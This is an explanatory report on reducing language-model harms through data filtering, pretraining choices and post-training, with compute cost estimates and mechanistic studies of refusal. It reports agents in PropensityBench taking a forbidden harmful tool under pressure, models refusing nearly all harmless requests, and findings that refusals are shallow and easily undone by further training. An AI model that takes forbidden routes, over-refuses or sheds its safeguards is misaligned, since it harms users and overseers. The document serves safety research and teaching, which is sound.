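# Reducing harmful outputs of language models by modifying a trained model or by training from scratch

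## What are the harms, and at which stages of training can they be reduced?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and adding it to the text. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Because the training text comes largely from the web, a model learns abuse, prejudice, errors and dangerous know-how along with grammar and arithmetic. A developer can reduce these harms by changing the existing model's parameters or by training a new model under conditions that keep the harm out. Which works better depends on the harm and on when in training the model acquires it.

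### Six kinds of harm

Language models can produce toxic text even when the user means no harm. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) observe in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* that a model trained on web pages can continue a harmless opening with abuse. People also request toxic text deliberately, which costs them very little. The survey *LLM Harms* (2025) cites an experiment that produced 100,000 hateful tweets for $10.

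A model can also help with dangerous acts. One test prompt in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) is a request for a way to tamper with food so that it sickens people but tastes the same. A full answer is harmful even if it is polite and accurate.

Leaks of personal data start with documents that should not have been in the training text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give bank statements as a clear example in *Olmo 3*. A model trained on one may later repeat the customer's name and employer to a stranger.

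A model shows social bias when a question can't be answered from the text and the model answers with a stereotype. Suppose a passage mentions an old man and a young man with a new phone, and the model is asked which of them struggled with it. If the passage doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model names the old man. BBQ, one of the tests that Ettinger and colleagues run, includes many questions like this about age, gender, race and religion.

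Language models can also cause harm by stating falsehoods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. In one of its examples, a model answers a riddle about coffee beans with "sugar cube" and justifies the choice line by line. A fluent but wrong answer is more serious when the question is medical. In another example, a model is asked whether a 75-year-old with kidney disease should take a blood thinner, and even an experienced doctor needs time to check the reply.

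A model can misbehave even when no one makes a harmful request. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may choose a forbidden means to a legitimate end. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a safe tool that returned errors and a harmful tool that would finish the job. They explicitly warned the agents against the harmful tool, then applied pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on their measure of how readily a model takes the harmful route. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name, although the tool still did the same thing and the warning still applied.

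Any measure of harm involves someone's judgement, because lists of harms differ and their boundaries are unclear. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) sorts thirteen types of harm into four groups (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), but an agent that quietly misuses a tool fits none of them well. Whether an output is harmful also depends on context. Bengio and colleagues point out that an account of the weak points in a country's defences against biological attack can serve a teacher, a planner or an attacker. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" and instead had crowdworkers pick the worse of two replies.

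### One model, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because its makers, the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. It comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Developers can start reducing harms before training by filtering the data. Ettinger and colleagues cut a web collection of 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates, then sorted the rest into 24 topics, including adult content, and scored each page for quality. They filtered their academic PDFs separately for personal data. They used one language model to check the first page of each PDF for identity numbers, login details or sensitive facts about a particular person. They used a second to classify the type of document, since some types, such as conference papers, legitimately name their authors and their employers.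 The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs. Developers can add a filter at the same stage to keep dangerous subjects out of a model.

Pretraining then runs over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The model only predicts the next token, and in doing so it acquires languages, facts, programming skills and all sorts of opinions. At this stage a developer can change which documents are in the training data, their proportions, and the objective (the quantity to be minimised).

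The next stage is midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions with answers and the best of the web pages. About 6% of the mix was instruction data, in which a response follows a request. Olmo 3 was trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to handle long documents.

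Midtraining uses much less data than pretraining, so a developer can change its mix with relatively little text. A billion tokens of carefully chosen text make up 1% of Olmo 3's midtraining data but less than 0.02% of its pretraining data. Models may also retain more of what they see late in training. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on midtraining when they removed test questions from their data, citing earlier evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

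At this point there is a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions or of refusing to. Post-training supplies such habits, and for Olmo 3 it has three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses.
- Direct preference optimization shows it pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable.
- Reinforcement learning lets it produce its own responses and rewards the good ones.

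Developers train models for safety largely by adding more examples to the training data. The filtered data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers contains about 2.8 million prompts, of which about 90,000 come from three collections on when to refuse.

Post-training is much shorter than pretraining. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). A stage this short is unlikely to rewrite everything the model has learned. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions and finds that post-training changes how a model turns what it already represents into output.

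### The two approaches

A developer who trains a new model from scratch, starting from random parameters, can separately choose its data, training objective and architecture. The developer can leave harmful documents out of the data, as the Olmo 3 team did with its PDFs, or add documents that set a good example. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, was trained on data filtered for toxicity and personal information. It was also trained with the Goldfish loss, an objective that skips some of the tokens in each passage so that the model is less able to recite it word for word. The developer can also try to design the architecture, the layout of the network, so that knowledge of one subject collects in a part that can later be removed.

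Modification starts from the parameters of an existing model and aims either to change the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse, or to remove knowledge. The usual method for changing behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. Removing knowledge usually involves unlearning, which tries to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain material. It can be hard to tell from a model's responses whether a method has removed knowledge or only changed behaviour. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) distinguishes genuine removal from superficial suppression by training the altered model further and measuring whether the knowledge comes back.

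Some methods fall between the two approaches. Continued pretraining gives a finished base model more documents to predict. Distillation trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", so the student can start from scratch and still gain much of the teacher's ability. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as the Olmo 3 team did by filtering its data and training its models to refuse. But someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot change its pretraining, and has to modify the model or train a new one. Alongside both approaches, developers also use methods that don't change the model's parameters, such as prompts, decoding methods (which steer the choice of each token) and output classifiers.

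### Capability and propensity

A model that has learned a dangerous fact, such as a step in making a nerve agent, may still decline to state it when a user asks. Such a model has the capability to state the fact, meaning it is able to, but a low propensity, meaning it tends not to. Refusal training targets propensity, while data filtering and unlearning, when aimed at knowledge, aim to reduce capability.

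The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a later version of Olmo 3, shows how far apart the two can be. Ettinger and colleagues found its responses safe on 96.0% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They also gave it multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that bears on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It got only 33.5% of them wrong, where blind guessing among four options would miss 75%. Over the three steps of post-training its HarmBench score rose from 90.5% to 96.0%, while its WMDP errors fell from 39.4% to 33.5%. So as the model became less willing to help with harm, it became, if anything, better at answering the hazardous questions. (Some of that gain may be a matter of form, since the scoring accepts only correctly formatted answers.)

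An attacker may be able to extract a fact that is still in the model's parameters by using a clever prompt or some further training. If the fact is missing, there is nothing to extract, but the model may still be willing to help a user who supplies it, for example by pasting in the right textbook chapter.

Propensity needs its own tests for the same reason. Sehwag and colleagues made their two tools equally effective for the task, so that a model's choice between them would show inclination rather than skill. They found that general capability was a poor predictor of how safely a model would choose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends item response theory, the statistics used in many school examinations, to traits such as risk aversion. Models with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in their performance on its tasks.

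Of the six harms, help with weapons and leaks of personal data depend on particular knowledge, which a developer might keep out of the model. Toxicity, bias and misconduct seem to depend more on what a model tends to do than on what it knows, because any model that can discuss insults can also produce them. Consistent with this, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

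### How researchers measure harm

A toxicity score is a rating from 0 to 1 that a separate program gives a piece of text. Saglam and Kalogerias had models generate three 20-token continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective, a widely used rating service. They used 0.5 as the threshold for toxic text, which agrees with human raters 88% of the time. Perspective changes over the years, so toxicity scores from papers of different dates can't safely be compared. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore had to rescore all the older methods before comparing them with their own.

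For harmful requests the standard measure is the attack success rate. *SafeThinker* (2026) defines it as the share of responses that a judging model classifies as harmful:

attack success rate = harmful responses ÷ all responses to the test requests

How harmful a model appears depends on what the evaluation measures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* scores harmfulness and compliance with separate classifiers, because a model can agree to a dangerous request and then produce nothing useful.

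A model can also easily get a low attack success rate by refusing everything. In a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, the models that were hardest to attack generated sixteen replies and offered only the least harmful, and they tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, using harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses two test sets for attack success and five for over-refusal.

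WildJailbreak covers both sides, with 2,000 harmful requests in disguise and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. Ettinger and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | 86.9% |
| The same, after preference optimization | 51.5% | 99.6% |
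| The same, final version | 60.5% | 98.8% |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.6% | 5.7% |

K2-V2 has by far the best safety score in the first column, but the second column shows that it refused nearly every request, including harmless ones. A single step of Olmo's post-training lowered its refusal score by 32 points and raised its score on harmless requests by about 13. Whether that was an improvement depends on who will use the model and for what.

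The last measure is the safety tax, the general ability or helpfulness that a model loses to a safety method. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a model to refuse in a psychologically supportive way. The quality of its refusals rose by 28%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 4 points. The tax can depend heavily on how the model is trained. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse dangerous questions and questions beyond their knowledge. Models trained on the dangerous questions first refused well but lost a good deal of general capability. Models trained in the opposite order learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general capability.

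## How much does each approach cost?

Modifying a trained model usually costs a small fraction of what it cost to train, because fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. Training a new model only to fix a harm is therefore usually much more expensive, but a developer who was going to train one anyway can often make its training data safer for little extra.

### Estimating the cost of training

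Researchers estimate the computing that a training run needs with a rule from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. To predict a token, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter.

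Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. By the rule, one such run takes:

6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.1 × 10²¹ operations

Each pretraining run used 32 H100 GPUs, chips that Nvidia makes for data centres and that do many calculations at once, for six to seven days. That is between 4,600 and 5,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Fine-tuning took about four H100s for less than four hours, or under about 16 GPU-hours. Pretraining therefore used roughly 300 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning. Pretraining on more text would raise this ratio, and fine-tuning for longer would lower it.

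The rule also works reasonably well for larger models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports about 20,000 H100-hours for each run, which trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The rule gives 2.3 × 10²² operations for such a run, 3.7 times the figure for the smaller model, and the run used about four times as many GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning used only about 4 billion tokens, 0.7% of the 550 billion.

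GPU-hours also depend on how efficiently a job uses the chips. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens in about 15,600 H100-hours each, or five days on 128 chips. They measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Their chips averaged 558 trillion operations a second, 56% of Nvidia's quoted maximum.

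### What a filter costs

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove pretraining documents that teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so that their models would lack it. First, a program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. ModernBERT, a small language model, then classifies the rest to determine which to remove.

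They counted the operations for each part of the job, including the work of preparing the filter with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model:

| Job | Operations | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Generating synthetic data with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
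| Filtering the midtraining data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

The filter's computation totals 0.83% of the operations in one training run. Running Llama 3.3 70B accounts for about two thirds of that, and a developer who reuses the filter doesn't have to repeat that work. O'Brien and colleagues also calculated a total of 0.61% for a version that applies only the list of terms to the pretraining data and both stages to the midtraining data. The share could be smaller for a larger model, since the filter's computation depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it.

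The same filter looks much more demanding when measured in GPU-hours. Filtering took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of what a training run takes.

Part of the explanation is that the 0.83% leaves out work done on ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the search for technical terms. If the team had the whole cluster reserved, most of its GPUs may have stood idle while the CPUs searched about 500 million documents. This is consistent with the numbers, since at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training, 80 H100s could do the two filtering jobs in the table in about half an hour, and everything in the table in under two hours. Slow data loading or inefficient use of the GPUs by ModernBERT might also account for some of the time, but the paper doesn't break down the 1.5 days. A team that ran the search on cheap CPUs and rented GPUs only for ModernBERT could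 probably get much closer to 0.83%.

### Full cost and marginal cost

Suppose a developer discovers that a finished model, similar to those O'Brien and colleagues trained, contains too much knowledge of dangerous viruses. To fix this by filtering, the developer has to filter the data and train the model again, which takes about 18,500 GPU-hours, and then repeat the post-training. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, filtering adds at most 2,880 GPU-hours.

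Adding good examples also takes little extra computing. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, and these documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. Training on 1% more tokens takes about 1% more computing, or around 200 H100-hours.

Writing the synthetic documents also takes computation. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens. Half of the documents described AI systems behaving badly and were used to train a comparison model. Among the six models whose size is public, the largest have 32 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, a model of that size needs about 64 billion operations to write one token. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 41 billion. So writing synthetic documents for a small model can take more computation than training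 the model on them. The computation spent on writing would matter much less if the model being trained had hundreds of billions of parameters.

Filtering also reduces the amount of text available for training. Tice and colleagues trained a model on data without most discussion of AI, and their filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. That left 453.5 billion distinct tokens, so they had to repeat some documents to get back to 500 billion. This loss is minor for a developer with text to spare, but more serious for one already using all the good text available.

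These marginal costs also exclude the experiments a developer needs to find out what to change. Each experiment on pretraining is itself a pretraining run. Sam and colleagues compared four schedules for introducing safety data, and one run for each would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, whereas a team can test a new fine-tuning recipe in an afternoon. Experiments on pretraining would take much less compute if developers could make the change late in the run. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them only in the last 10%.

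### Is post-training still cheap?

When reinforcement learning from human feedback was new, post-training took very little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together added less than 2%.

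The share has grown since then, and figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how quickly. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives about 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining and only 5,000 for post-training. In 2025 DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours, more than 5% of the pretraining figure, for the reinforcement learning and related work behind R1, a model built on the same base that reasons at length before it answers. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of over 10% of the cost of pretraining for DeepSeek-V3.2. The American company xAI seems to have gone further. It said when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had run the model's reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale".

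Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing, partly because the model has to generate the text it learns from. It may generate many long answers to a single problem, one token at a time, which uses GPUs inefficiently. The answers then have to be scored. Token counts can therefore understate how much computing post-training takes. Olmo 3's post-training used a small share of the tokens but probably a larger share of the computing.

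It is harder to say how the leading American companies divided their computing in 2026. AI companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has started to disclose more, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three things to track, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well AI agents are overseen.

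Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is about 16,000 times the computing in one of Sam and colleagues' runs. It covers both pretraining and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum comment that cites a clarification on Twitter. The figure doesn't show how the computing was divided between the two.

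There is indirect evidence that post-training now accounts for much of models' capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In his comparison, as reported by Radar Digital, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. Gains like these give developers a good reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, but they don't show how much developers spent.

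Post-training as a whole is no longer reliably cheap, but safety training often still is. Much of the growth in post-training costs has come from teaching models skills such as mathematics and programming, and a developer can add a short course of refusal training afterwards without repeating that work. But if a long reinforcement learning run caused the harm, the developer may have to repeat some of that run. Expensive post-training also makes training from scratch more expensive, because a new base model needs post-training too.

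Some ways of modifying a trained model need a lot of computing. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing TAR, a method meant to make safeguards harder to remove, partly for this reason.

### Labels, data and delay

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the rankings. Developers can now get much of this kind of data from existing collections. Tice and colleagues took 150,000 safety examples for their supervised fine-tuning from three such collections.

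Filters need labels as well. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that an earlier project had collected as examples of worrying biological knowledge, along with 66,360 papers on ordinary biology. They also had Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 web documents, because a filter trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. For other subjects, there may be no such collection, and a developer would have to pay experts to make one.

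Synthetic data is easier to share, so the first team to build a synthetic dataset bears most of the cost. Sam and colleagues, for example, used data from an earlier project instead of making their own. It consisted of harmful web pages that an 8-billion-parameter model had rewritten with explanations of the danger.

Time can matter more than money when a developer discovers a harm after release. Sam and colleagues could fine-tune a model in an afternoon but needed about a week to pretrain one. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took nearly two months on 2,048 GPUs, and a retrained model also needs post-training and testing before release. Meanwhile, the developer has to withdraw the flawed model or keep it in service. The sensible course is usually to fine-tune the current model at once and put better data into the next planned run. Neither step fixes copies of an open-weight model that people have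 already downloaded.

### Who can afford to pretrain a model?

The DeepSeek-V3 report assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At that price, Sam and colleagues could fine-tune a model for about $30 and pretrain one for about $10,000. One of Tice and colleagues' runs would cost about $40,000.

A whole research project costs more than a single run. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, which a government institute or a well-funded nonprofit can afford. They trained until their unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a test of hazardous biology, without trying to match the best models of similar size, and spent the rest of their budget on experiments with filters.

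A competitive model costs far more. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 50 million H100-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached, and would cost about $100 million at $2 an hour. Few organisations can spend that much on one model, let alone train a second to measure a filter's effect. This is a major reason published experiments on safer pretraining tend to use models with a few billion parameters, so there is some doubt about how well their results apply to the largest models.

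IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms with many of the recent gains in AI capability. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, more groups will be able to afford to train a useful model from scratch on data they choose, even if the most capable models remain too expensive for them.

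## How does post-training make a model refuse, and how lasting is the change?

Post-training can teach a model to refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request, and it takes little compute. But the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, including the ability to write the answers it now refuses to give. Anyone who can change the parameters can usually restore those answers with a little more training.

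### Imitating chosen answers

Suppose a user asks a base model how to break into a house. The model may well continue with instructions, because the web contains such text. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes a better answer, such as a short refusal, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. The model goes through the written answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss:

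loss = −(sum of log P(token, given the request and the answer so far))

If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the token adds only 0.1. Pretraining uses the same loss, but in fine-tuning developers usually count only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

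A model trained on enough varied examples of refusals also refuses harmful requests that it never saw in training. Developers also train the model on harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may start to refuse everything.

### Learning from preferences

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to collect comparisons between answers than to get experts to write good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such comparisons. It usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning:

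1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, to predict the raters' choices.
3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

A standard formula connects the scores to the raters' choices:

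P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If a refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer scores 0, the formula gives an 88% chance that a rater prefers the refusal.

The reward model is only reliable on text similar to the answers it learned from. If training pursued the score alone, the model could drift into strange text that scores well by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise this instead:

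average score − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that counts.

A language model can also do the raters' job. Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which people only write a rubric, such as "the better answer gives less help to somebody planning violence", and a model applies it to pairs of answers. Anthropic called its 2022 version of this method constitutional AI, after the list of principles that the judging model applies. A developer can then change the policy by rewriting a principle and having the model judge the pairs again, which is much quicker than hiring people to do it. But if the judging model misapplies a principle, the trained model learns to make the same mistake.

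### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. They started from the objective above, the average score minus the penalty. For any given scores, the best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(score ÷ β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same relation can be read backwards. If the trained model makes an answer more probable than the starting model did, the answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of that increase, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. This term cancels when two answers are compared, which leaves a simple loss:

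loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer))

The log-ratio of an answer is log(p ÷ q), where p is the answer's probability under the model in training and q is its probability under the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a probability.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has raised the log-ratio of a refusal to +2 and lowered that of a harmful answer to −3. The refusal is then about 7 times as probable as before, and the harmful answer about a twentieth as probable:

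0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5

σ(0.5) = 0.622

loss = −log 0.622 = 0.474

Each pair's influence on the parameters also shrinks as the model learns it, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In this example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.378.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It would also be 0.474 if they were −1 and −6, although the refusal would then have become less probable. The loss also doesn't depend on where in the answer the change occurs. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the whole fall of 3 could come from the first token. A model could reduce its loss by making "Sure" an unlikely opening and leaving everything after it unchanged.

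### From 80 examples to current practice

Early experiments needed little data to change a model's behavior. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote down how GPT-3 should treat sensitive topics, then fine-tuned it on 80 questions with carefully written answers. Most of the questions were on broad subjects such as history and science, and ten covered subjects where the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. Toxicity scores fell at every model size, with the largest drop in the largest model. On most tests of ability, that model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

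To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison trained other copies on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. These copies were less toxic than the original but more toxic than the model trained on the 80 answers. Stereotypes were harder to remove. Before fine-tuning, the words most associated with women were about motherhood, anatomy or abuse. Afterwards, they included words such as "independent", but also "tomboy". Solaiman and Dennison argued for fine-tuning partly because different applications need different behaviour, and training a large model from scratch for each one would not scale.

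Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. It also scored lower on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of this loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into its reinforcement learning.

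In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful replies from language models. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to provoke as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while plain models of the same sizes did not.

Developers still use the same basic methods. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) list supervised fine-tuning on safety examples, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and reinforcement learning with rewards designed specifically for safety. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning that included two public safety datasets, and its attack success rate was close to zero on two collections of direct harmful requests.

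Even a small model can learn to refuse direct requests. Disguised requests are harder to refuse. Olmo 3.1, for example, has a much lower safety score on WildJailbreak than on HarmBench. Li and colleagues rank attacks by how hard they are to resist. Direct requests are the easiest, followed by manipulation of the prompt or of the opening of the answer, and then by further training. Their model with ordinary post-training remained vulnerable to every attack harder than a direct request.

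### Does the old ability survive?

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside a model before and after DPO (direct preference optimization) to see what had happened to its ability to write toxic text. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 pairs of vectors (lists of numbers). In each pair, the key vector determines how strongly the pair responds to the current text, and the value vector then makes certain words more probable.

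Lee and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity. They used it to pick out 128 value vectors that seemed to promote toxicity. One of them made "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more probable. When they subtracted a single vector from the model's activity as it generated text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that these vectors help to cause toxic text.

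They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. The parameters hardly changed. The cosine similarity between each parameter vector and its earlier version was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The toxic value vectors remained but were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift that kept the model's activations away from the regions where the toxic keys respond.

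If this explanation is right, making those keys more sensitive should bring the toxicity back. When Lee and colleagues did this to seven of them, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. The model still predicted ordinary text equally well. The experiment covers only one small, old model and one harm, but it explains in unusual detail how a model can stop doing something without losing the ability to do it.

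Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found something similar in models that they trained themselves. They taught some models to count particular letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter "b", using strings that often had exactly one more "b" than "a". Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining instead counted the "a"s as before and added one. The paper calls such an addition a wrapper, because it leaves the old ability intact. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting "a"s. Removing neurons worked best after fine-tuning in small steps, which is common in practice. Larger steps sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

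They also ran a more realistic test on models that write children's stories. They taught the models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to avoid twists, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they trained another model on stories without twists and then taught it to write them. The most useful comparison is with models that had the same share of twists as the control at the start:

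| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 training steps | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them (larger steps) | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them (smaller steps) | 12% | 44% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% |

The models that had once learned about twists recovered faster, so fine-tuning had not fully deleted the ability. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only a few stories, perhaps 16, so the exact values may not mean much. But the training loss also supports this conclusion. In the models that had learned about twists, it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

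Lee and colleagues found the change spread thinly over the whole network, while Jain and colleagues often found it in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, may favour many small changes over a few large ones. In both studies the old ability was easy to recover.

### Why are refusals often only a few tokens deep?

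Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For a version of Google's Gemma, 96.7% of responses began with "I am unable".

These openings strongly influence whether the rest of the answer is harmful. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced it to start with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had no safety training, but it had learned in pretraining that text starting with "I cannot fulfill" rarely goes on to fulfil the request. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching only the opening and relying on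 pretraining for the rest.

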